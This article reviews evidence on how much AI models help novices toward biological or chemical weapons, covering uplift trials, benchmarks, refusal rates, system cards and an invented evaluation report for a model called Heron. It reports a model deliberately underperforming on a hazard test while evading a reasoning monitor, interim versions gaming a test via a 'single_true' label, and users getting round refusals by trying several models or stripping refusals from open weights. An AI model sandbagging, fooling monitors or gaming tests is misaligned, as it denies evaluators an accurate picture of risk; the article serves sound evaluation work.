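On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, compared with 22.2% for experts who had no AI. On practical questions about human pathogens, the corresponding scores were 10.4%, 41.3% and 31.0%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that experts also took. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half.

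Models produced no gain on one task, a long virology design exercise. People with the internet scored 58.2% and people with models scored 53.4%, a difference that was not significant. Both groups had received the published paper the exercise was based on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants therefore had to read the paper rather than search for information. If so, the result is direct evidence for the fifth assumption in the table, because a model adds little for someone who already has the right document.

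### Worse than the model alone

Novices with models often did worse than the models did by themselves.

| Test | Novices with models, % | Models alone, % |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3 | 49.2 (best model) |
| LAB-Bench, on practical research skills | 42.2 | 60.5 (best model) |
| Human pathogens | 41.3 | 41.1 (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, on expert knowledge | 27.8 | 21.1 (best model) |

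On the molecular biology questions, a novice who copied the best model's answers would have scored nearly twice as high. Novices had several models to choose from and no reliable way to tell which was right. About 83% of those with models tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure what to do when models gave different answers. Those who deferred more to the models' answers tended to do better.

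The last row may be misleading. Some participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam posted in full online, so Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on it early. A human advantage on that test is therefore weak evidence that people and models do better together.

Participants were also overconfident. When people with models said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for the internet group. A confident mistake loses one mark on a computer-based test but might waste a week's work and the materials in a laboratory.

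The study has other weaknesses. Only ten people answered the written questions, some participants had tested language models before, and everyone knew whether they had a model. Pay for the written questions did not depend on performance, so people who had to search through papers without help may have given up sooner. But the effect is large, and these problems seem unlikely to explain all of it.

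### Two studies of much the same models

Both studies used models from mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so newer models can't explain why one found a large gain and the other a small, uncertain one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

The type of question probably matters too. Zhang and colleagues gave participants a written problem, often with a list of statements to choose from. This format removes the need for the first assumption, because an expert has already worked out what to ask, and the fourth hardly matters, because nobody has to carry anything out. In the laboratory trial, participants had to notice what had gone wrong, describe it and act on the reply.

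The two headline numbers are also in different units. In the laboratory trial, the gain in growing cells is 1.25 as a ratio of success rates but 1.79 as an odds ratio. "Uplift" can refer to either of these or to other quantities. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift study" as a main term because the term doesn't specify the study design, the quantity to be estimated, or the direction of the effect.

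### Why a knowledge score can mislead

Answering a closed-answer test is easier for a model than helping a novice. Experts write the questions in technical language and include the relevant details. The model only has to recognise the answer rather than produce it, and there are no follow-up questions. Hong and colleagues think that novices may not know enough to notice an incomplete reply or ask a useful follow-up question, whereas an expert can make use of the same reply. A high score may therefore be a better guide to how much a model helps a trained biologist than to how much it helps a novice.

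A person also needs hands-on skill and materials. The laboratory trial tested skill but not the ability to obtain materials, because the team provided an equipped laboratory and an inventory. Someone working alone would have to obtain all of that and then join the separate tasks into one process. In this respect, even the modest gain in the trial may overstate how much a model helps a person complete the whole process.

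A knowledge score can also understate real-world uplift. The usual test gives a model one attempt at each question, without tools, but a user can keep asking for hours. On most of the tests by Zhang and colleagues, people with models improved their scores as they kept working, while the internet group's scores hardly changed. A search tool can supply facts that a model lacks, as O'Brien and colleagues found with their filtered models. Scores on a saturated test hardly rise when a model improves further.

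Agents may matter even more. The largest gain in the computer study, from an average score of 16.7% to 77.8%, was on a task in which participants wrote code to split a DNA sequence into fragments. The task comes from *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for agents. *ABC-Bench* recommends matching tasks to the steps of a pathway to harm and comparing the results with human scores. This measures something closer to real capability than a quiz does, but both groups in the study scored zero on another of the tasks, so a gain on one step doesn't guarantee that a person could complete the next.

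Multiplying the success rates for such steps can make a whole process look much harder than it is for the most able people, who are also the ones an evaluator should worry about most. In the internet group of the laboratory trial, 11.8% of people produced the virus and 18.4% assembled the DNA. If the two outcomes were independent, about 2% would have done both. The actual figure was 6.6%, because the same capable people tended to succeed at both.

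Newer models are the most obvious reason to expect more uplift than the trial found. The best scores on the Virology Capabilities Test are now well above o3's. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, because models, specialised biology tools and people's skill in using them are all improving. But in their trial, how much participants used the models, measured in tokens generated, did not predict their success at growing cells.

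### Why a refusal rate can mislead

A model that rarely refuses may look more dangerous than it is, because its answers give little help if they are wrong or the user can't apply them. The models in the laboratory trial had no safety classifiers, but 95% of the people who used them failed to complete the core tasks.

A high refusal rate may make a model look safer than it is, because people can use more than one model. Suppose three chatbots each independently refuse 90% of dangerous questions. All three would refuse only 73% (0.9³), so a person who tried each in turn would get an answer to 27%. Real chatbots' refusals overlap, which lowers the 27%, but their safeguards also differ in strictness. Marshall and colleagues call trying several models this way "safeguard arbitrage" and argue for a common minimum standard across developers.

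Refusals may also do little to delay a determined user, but Zhang and colleagues go too far in concluding that safeguards hardly limited misuse. They report that 89.6% of people with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past safeguards, but this figure comes from an automated reading of participants' notes that counted silence as a lack of difficulty. The same process labelled 22% of the internet group with "LLM refusal", although they had no model, so the labels seem unreliable. The tasks were also research questions, which many models would answer anyway.

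They also suggest that a plausible wrong answer may deter a malicious user better than a refusal, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. They didn't design their study to test this. A developer who adopted the idea would also mislead honest researchers and make the model harder to evaluate, since it would rarely refuse and would score low on knowledge tests despite having the knowledge.

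Refusals can also distort an uplift study. In the virology design exercise, two of the four models tested on their own refused most or all of the prompts, and each refusal scored zero. The models' average therefore understated their knowledge and made the novices look better by comparison.

### Predicting uplift from scores

Trials with people take months, while companies release new models every few weeks. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes estimating uplift from benchmark scores with a regression:

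U = β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Here U is the uplift, each B is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is that benchmark's weight, estimated from past trials. Evaluators would then run new trials only as spot checks, or when the predicted uplift passed a threshold set in advance.

The idea is sensible, but very little data exists to fit such a formula. To estimate even two weights and check the fit, researchers would need comparable uplift measurements for at least three models. The laboratory trial supplies only one data point, because participants switched freely between models from three companies.

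*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) comes closest to a comparison across models. For Claude Opus 4, it lists a virology score of about 35% and a 1.82-fold uplift in marks for written protocols. For a later model from 2025, the figures are about 38% and 1.97-fold. For a 2026 model that scored about 52%, it describes the uplift only as "modest". With only two numerical uplift figures, this comparison can't establish a trend. The paper describes uplift in access to information as large, and uplift over the whole path to an attack as low, uncertain and not steadily rising.

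In the computer study, a model's own score was a poor guide to what people achieved with it, even on identical questions. Novices with models scored about the same as the average model on the human-pathogen questions, but only half as high as the best model on the molecular biology questions.

### Newer and smaller trials

There seem to be no reported results from laboratory trials of novices using 2026 models, though Reflection AI has begun one. For the release of Beam, it ran a small study in which novices wrote plans for reconstructing a virus with help from either Beam or Kimi K3. Graders checked for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain, but nobody tested the plans in a laboratory.

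The choice of Kimi K3 changes the fifth assumption. Anyone can already download that model, so the study measures what Beam adds to available AI rather than to a search engine. This is a reasonable comparison for a company about to publish a model's weights. But if studies compare each new model only with the last one, small increases could add up to a large one that no single study detects.

Reflection AI also concludes more than the study can support. It says that, because the sample was small and included a significant outlier, it can conclude only that neither model gives novices material uplift. But a small sample with an outlier is a reason to leave the question open, and a difference between two models, whatever its size, can't show whether either helps novices more than the internet does.

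An earlier study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), was too small to give statistically significant results. It suggests that future work should observe how people and models interact and find out why help succeeds or fails, instead of concentrating on significance. The records from the larger trial support this approach because they trace the trouble with assembling DNA to the models' errors about sequences and materials, which completion rates alone could not have shown.

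### Chemistry

Chemistry appears to have no published equivalent of the laboratory trial, and the evidence there comes mostly from question sets. Shanghai AI Lab found that all the leading models it tested beat the human expert score of 43.3% on WMDP's chemistry questions, and takes this as a sign of "widespread access to dual-use chemical knowledge". Scale AI's DualChem is harder, but it too measures models' answers rather than people's performance.

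The closest thing to a chemistry trial is a study of written plans, run by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) recruited non-experts to plan hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Participants in the chemical part needed at least one college-level chemistry course but could not have a chemistry degree. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a model.

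The study separates two ways a model might help. One group planned with a model from the start, and the team compared that group's plans with those of people who had only public tools. Another group planned without a model on the first day and revised the plan with one on the second. A model could be poor at helping a beginner start a plan but good at finding faults in an existing one, and a single comparison would not show this.

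Some plans made with a model were rated equal to expert instruction, but the team confirmed material uplift only in the radiological area. That is mildly reassuring for chemistry, though there could still be an effect too small or too variable to confirm. The result also covers only written plans, not obtaining or handling materials.

Amazon also uses WMDP's chemistry questions. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) reports scores within the usual range for leading models, alongside uplift studies with people. Amazon's threshold is whether a non-expert could reliably produce and use a weapon with the model's instruction, and multiple-choice scores cannot show this.

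Laboratory results from biology may not carry over to chemistry, because the materials, equipment and manual skills differ. A chemistry trial could compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet, using harmless compounds much as Hong and colleagues used harmless biological materials.

### Whether the evidence shows meaningful risk

Zhang and colleagues argue that it does. They write that models may be lowering one of the main historical barriers to biological weapons, the need for specialised expertise and tacit skill learned by doing. They want governments and developers either to show that models don't make dangerous biology easier or to add much stronger safeguards before making them widely available. Their results support the claim about expertise, but they had no evidence on bench skill. The trial that did test it found only a modest and uncertain benefit.

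That laboratory trial and an earlier RAND study, both of which sceptics can cite, were inconclusive, and together they are not evidence of safety. As Gupta and colleagues describe it, RAND assigned 15 teams to plan biological attacks with or without a model and found no significant difference in the quality of the plans. But the models dated from the summer of 2023, and with so few teams the study could have detected only a very large effect. The laboratory trial does make a tenfold gain on a typical task very unlikely for models of its time.

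Part of the disagreement is about who has to prove what. Someone who thinks a single successful attack could kill millions will want strong evidence that uplift is small, and an upper limit of 2.62 is not very reassuring. Someone who worries more about the downsides of restrictions will want strong evidence that uplift is large before accepting them. An interval from 0.74 to 2.62 doesn't give either of them the evidence they want.

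They also disagree about what has prevented attacks so far. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of people who try multiplied by the chance that each succeeds. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that people with the skills don't necessarily want to use a biological weapon. If few skilled people have a motive, helping novices might still matter, because there are many more of them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes this argument in an essay that the article quotes. He fears that there are many malicious but otherwise average people, and that if killing on a large scale became easy, one of them would eventually do it.

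Most evaluations test how well a model can guide someone through designing and producing a pathogen, according to Transformer. Götting says in the article that researchers understand the operational side somewhat less well. Aum Shinrikyo failed at that stage after making its nerve agent. A model that helped with logistics could raise an attack's chance of success without scoring any differently on biology or chemistry questions.

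Trials with volunteers can estimate how much a model improves a person's chance of success, but not how many people would try or whether an easier route would lead more people to try.

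## Using the results in a release decision

A developer has to decide whether to release a model, and with which safeguards, long before anyone could finish a laboratory trial on it. The developer can use test results to rule a risk out, by showing that the model lacks something an attacker would need from it, or to rule a risk in, by showing that the model would give people material help.

Ruling a risk in takes more evidence than ruling it out. A model can't pass on knowledge it doesn't have, so one convincing failure can be enough to rule out that kind of help. But a model that has the knowledge may still not help a user who asks the wrong question or can't carry out the answer.

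### How much a pass or a failure tells us

Imagine a new model that we think has a 50% chance of giving novices material uplift, which is odds of 1 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the new odds after a test result:

odds after = odds before × P(result | uplift) / P(result | no uplift)

The table applies the rule to three invented knowledge tests. The pass rates are assumptions, and the last two columns follow from them.

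| Test | Pass rate, models that give uplift | Pass rate, models that don't | Chance of uplift after a pass | Chance of uplift after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well checked | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Refusals marked as wrong | 70% | 60% | 54% | 43% |
| Saturated | 99% | 97% | 51% | 25% |

A failure on the well-checked test multiplies the odds of uplift by 0.05 / 0.40, or 0.125, so the chance of uplift falls from 50% to 11%. A pass raises it only to 61%, because many models that give no uplift can also answer the questions. If the evaluator marks refusals as wrong, some models fail even though they could answer the questions, so a failure is much weaker evidence against uplift. Nearly every current model passes the saturated test, so a pass there changes the estimate by one percentage point.

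Before relying on a low score, a developer also has to be confident that the model was trying. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on WMDP fell from 84.8% to 68.9% when researchers told it to underperform. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The same monitor caught nearly all of those made by the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that it tends to underperform on its own. Still, OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that underperformed covertly.

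### Known weapons and novices

Anthropic and OpenAI each judge their models against two levels of danger. The lower level covers helping people with little training make known weapons, and the higher level covers novel weapons and help for experts. Google DeepMind has a critical level, with an alert threshold below it as an early warning.

| Model | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1: treated as reached | CB-2: not reached |
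| GPT-6 Astra | High: treated as reached | Critical: not reached |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Alert threshold: reached | Critical Capability Level: not reached |

OpenAI publishes the most detail about the lower level. It ran four tests of practical laboratory knowledge on Astra, two with fixed answers and two with open-ended answers. All figures except the number of questions are percentages.

| Test | Questions | Answers | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
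|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (the VCT) | 322 | Fixed list | 31 | 55.8 | 63.1 |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | Open | 54 | 41.4 | 45.4 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | Fixed list | 80 | 63.3 | 90.0 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | Open | 36.4 | 48.4 | 63.5 |

OpenAI based the thresholds on human experts' answers. For the tacit-knowledge test, the threshold is the score earned by giving the most common expert answer to each question. For the other three, it is the score that about 80% of experts fall below.

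OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get a cautious upper limit on what the model knows. By that measure Astra passes three thresholds, but by its ordinary scores it passes only two. The difference comes from the tacit-knowledge test, where the percentages correspond to 38 right answers, 16 refusals and 6 wrong answers. To reach the threshold of 48, Astra would have needed to get 10 of the 16 refused questions right. Guessing would get about four right. If Astra were as accurate on those questions as on the ones it answered, it would have got about 14 right. It probably would have passed, but the test can't confirm this.

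Counting refusals as correct gives an upper limit on a model's score, which can help rule a risk out. If even that limit falls below the threshold, as on ProtocolQA, refusals can't explain the shortfall. The method can't show that a risk is present, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some of Astra's adjusted scores mostly to safety training, not to greater capability.

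A score below an expert threshold, such as Astra's on ProtocolQA, doesn't rule out uplift for novices, because someone who knows less than a good specialist can still teach a beginner a great deal.

OpenAI thinks two of the three tests Astra passed may be saturated, which leaves the virology test as the clearest evidence among the four. It also draws on outside testing, earlier laboratory studies with people, and red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful help from the model. OpenAI has neither ruled out nor confirmed the risk, and it describes the High designation as a precaution that further laboratory studies might change.

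None of the four tests covers chemistry. OpenAI considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones and uses its biology results as indicators for both fields. Prioritizing biology is defensible, but relying on biology results alone could miss a model that is much stronger in chemistry.

Anthropic reached a similar position on Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The evidence in its *System card* (2025) included fixed-answer questions on virology and laboratory skills, long virology tasks, trials in which people planned how to acquire a weapon, and expert red-teaming. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published in June, still included the VCT among the CB-1 tests.

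Anthropic again treats CB-1 as reached for Opus 5.5 and applies the same expanded biological safeguards as for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, according to its *System Card* (22 September 2026). The card's summary of the chemical and biological results doesn't specify how Anthropic scored refusals or whether it used a helpful-only version, although the card reports that Anthropic used one to test influence campaigns. Once a developer assumes that a model has the lower level of capability, another high score on a knowledge test doesn't change the release decision, which then depends mainly on the quality of the safeguards.

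In February 2026, Anthropic also adopted a policy that puts less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. This lets the company give a saturated test less weight, but it makes the decision harder for outsiders to check, because the company has not committed in advance to act on any particular result.

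Marshall and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed below the critical level, and DeepMind added precautionary safeguards to both. Marshall and colleagues report only these outcomes, not how much the decision relied on closed-answer tests, how DeepMind treated refusals, or what human evidence it had.

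### Novel weapons and experts

At the higher level, the companies do claim to rule out the risk. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic argues that the model's weaknesses limit its ability to replace scarce human experts. The model's results differed only modestly from those of Claude Mythos 5.1, and it still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in that model.

The argument is valid in form, because a model that fails at something essential can't replace an expert. But it depends on tests hard enough to expose such failures in each new model. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, reports that Anthropic used both human-run and automated evaluations. The newest automated one that MCNAIR knew of was an RNA sequence design task, which Anthropic had introduced in May with Claude Opus 4.8, more than three months before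 Mythos 5.1 came out.

Comparing each model with an earlier one can also hide gradual progress. Marshall and colleagues note that Anthropic judged Opus 4.7 effectively unchanged from Opus 4.6, and that it accepted that Opus 4.8 without safeguards would probably match or exceed 4.7. A threshold guards against this only if it stays fixed, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an updated threshold for novel weapons.

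OpenAI now uses four prediction tasks for its Critical level. Most are based on unpublished laboratory data, so a model can't just remember the answers. OpenAI reports results from a helpful-only version in areas where it has trained its models to refuse. In one task, the model predicts how small changes affect the function of a human protein. A perfect score is 1, and the threshold is 0.60. Astra scored 0.40 and its helpful-only version scored 0.35, so refusals don't explain the low score on this task.

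Astra stayed below the Critical threshold on all four tasks. OpenAI calls these thresholds preliminary and set them partly through a survey of 14 outside experts, so they are informed guesses about where the danger begins.

A test that OpenAI has just retired shows how a low score can mislead. The model had to find the one protein out of five that binds to a target, without being told how many of them bind. Picking one at random would succeed 20% of the time, but Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0%. A lack of biological knowledge can't explain a score so far below chance. The models may have chosen several proteins, or none. OpenAI also found that some interim versions had worked out the number from a label in the test software containing "single_true". Because of these faults, the test could not support any conclusion about risk.

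### Open weights and hosted models

The same results can justify different decisions depending on how the developer releases the model. Suppose a hosted model could answer 60% of dangerous questions correctly, but the service refuses 95% of them. If the service is equally likely to refuse questions the model can and can't answer, a user gets correct answers to 3% of the questions on the first try.

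If the developer publishes the weights and someone removes the refusals, the share rises to 60%. RAND found that removing refusals was cheap and easy for the open-weight models it tested. Publishing the weights therefore, in effect, also publishes a helpful-only version, so the developer should base the decision on that version's knowledge and on what people can do with it.

A company that hosts its own model has more options. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes one model offered in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology. A single knowledge score can apply to both forms, but each needs its own refusal test.

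The company can also correct its safeguards after release. According to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic cut Fable 5's blocks on biology requests by about 85% in August 2026 because too many of the blocked requests were harmless. The model still blocked dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. Organisations whose biological research is blocked by Opus 5.5's safeguards can apply to a verification programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). A developer that has published a model's weights can't restrict later users to verified scientists.

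Monitoring can detect a pattern across many requests that each look innocent. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic announced it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This is evidence that a developer hosting its own model can find suspicious users and cut them off. It also suggests that the other safeguards had let some of these users' work through. They were scientists, whereas most tests of uplift focus on novices.

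Hazardous knowledge still matters in a hosted model. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, points out that closed models can be tampered with too. She recommends several layers of defence, including checks on who can order DNA, early detection of misuse, and a rapid response to any attack. A developer controls only some of these, which is a reason not to rely on a good refusal rate alone.

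Blocking an open release may achieve little if the new model is no more capable than models that are already free to download. But developers need the knowledge test to find out whether the new model is more capable, so the availability of other models is no reason to skip it.

### What outside evaluators can add

Outside evaluators need access to several versions of a model to distinguish a lack of knowledge from a refusal. SecureBio had unusually good access to Astra before its release. It tested an ordinary version, a helpful-only version and two versions with safeguards, and OpenAI switched off its filters for the capability tests.

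SecureBio reported 57.8% on the virology test, leaving out refused questions. OpenAI's figures give about 60% when scored the same way (55.8 / 92.7). These results are close, given that the two teams may have tested slightly different versions. The gap between SecureBio's 57.8% and OpenAI's adjusted 63.1% is larger, partly because those scores treat refusals differently.

Access to the model isn't enough if the evaluator has little time. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether Astra's written reasoning could be used to monitor it, but could not complete the tests in which the model works as an agent. UK AISI reported that limited time had restricted the depth of its analysis. The interface it used also left out up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning in long simulated cyberattacks. These tests were not about biology, but the same restrictions would affect a biology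 evaluation.

Companies should therefore publish what outside testers had access to and for how long. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the organisations that tested the model before release. Readers can't tell from names alone whether an evaluator examined biology or had a version without refusals.

Government bodies such as UK AISI and CAISI, the US centre that worked on DualChem, can run the same private test on models from competing companies. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, who has an interest because his company builds such tests, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models learn the widely distributed ones. He said the government chose chemistry for DualChem. A public body can fill gaps this way when companies concentrate on biology. Fenkell also thinks that the government, not the company that builds the test, must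 analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

### A complete report for an invented model

The following report is for a hypothetical model called Heron. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Question set | 400 unpublished four-option proxy questions on biology; experts disputed 2% of the official answers |
| Room at the top | The best model so far scores 81% |
| Options-only baseline | 27%, compared with 25% for guessing |
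| Knowledge score | Helpful-only version, filters off: 260 right (65%) |
| Guess-corrected score | 0.53, with a 95% interval of 0.47 to 0.60 |
| Ordinary version, filters off | 256 right (64%) |
| Probability outside the list, ordinary version | 0.06 on average; above 0.5 for 20 questions, of which Heron got 12 right |
| Checks for hidden knowledge, helpful-only version | 66% after one worked example; 65% after further training on unrelated text; answers spread evenly over the four letters |
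| Open-book score | 92% with a relevant passage |
| Refusals | 94% of 300 dangerous prompts, ten runs each, on 14 September 2026, through the public programming interface with filters on |
| Source of refusals | The filter blocked 80% of requests, and the model declined 70% of the rest |
| Over-refusal | 7% of 200 harmless prompts, same date and interface |
| Uplift | In a laboratory trial with harmless materials, 13 of 60 novices finished with Heron's helpful-only version and 9 of 60 with the internet alone |
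| Chemistry | No tests |

Correcting for guessing with the options-only baseline of 27% instead of 25% lowers the score only from 0.53 to 0.52, so clues in the options make little difference. The ordinary and helpful-only versions score almost the same, and for most questions little probability falls outside the listed options, so refusals are not hiding much knowledge on this test. The checks for hidden knowledge found none beyond what the score shows, but they would not catch every form of deliberate underperformance.

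Refusal rates need to be reported with the date they were measured, because they can change. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), most models' rates stayed steady for a month, but one Anthropic model went from answering about 37% of harmless prompts to 57% in early November.

In the trial, the success rates were 21.7% with Heron and 15% without it, a ratio of 1.44. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.67 to 3.1, so the result is compatible with anything from Heron reducing a novice's chance of success by about a third to Heron roughly tripling it.

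The evidence supports this statement:

> Heron has roughly half of the biology knowledge this question set tests, and we cannot rule out that it would materially help a novice who got past its safeguards.

It does not support this more tempting one:

> Heron is safe to release, because it refuses 94% of dangerous requests and a trial found no significant uplift.

The developer couldn't use these results to claim either that Heron makes novices dangerous or that it doesn't. The refusal rate covers only single messages sent through one interface on one day, with no attempt to get around the safeguards. The knowledge score doesn't measure what people can do. The trial was too small to rule out a large effect, and its result could be due to chance.

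If the developer hosts Heron, it can treat the risk as not ruled out. It could release Heron with its filters on, monitor how people use it, repeat the refusal test regularly, and offer verified biologists a way to get answers to the 7% of harmless requests that Heron refuses. It would also need to test whether determined users can defeat the safeguards, which this report doesn't cover.

If the developer wants to publish the weights, the 94% no longer counts. The decision then depends on the knowledge score, the open-book score, the upper end of the trial's interval, and how Heron compares with models people can already download. On these figures, the developer has no basis for claiming that an open release would be low-risk.

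The developer could make a stronger statement if the helpful-only version had got 108 questions right (27%), with no improvement after the worked example or further training. The guess-corrected score would then be 0.03, with the top of its interval at about 0.08, and the developer could reasonably write that Heron has little of this knowledge in its own memory. An open-book score of 92% would still rule out the claim that Heron would be no help to someone who had the right documents.
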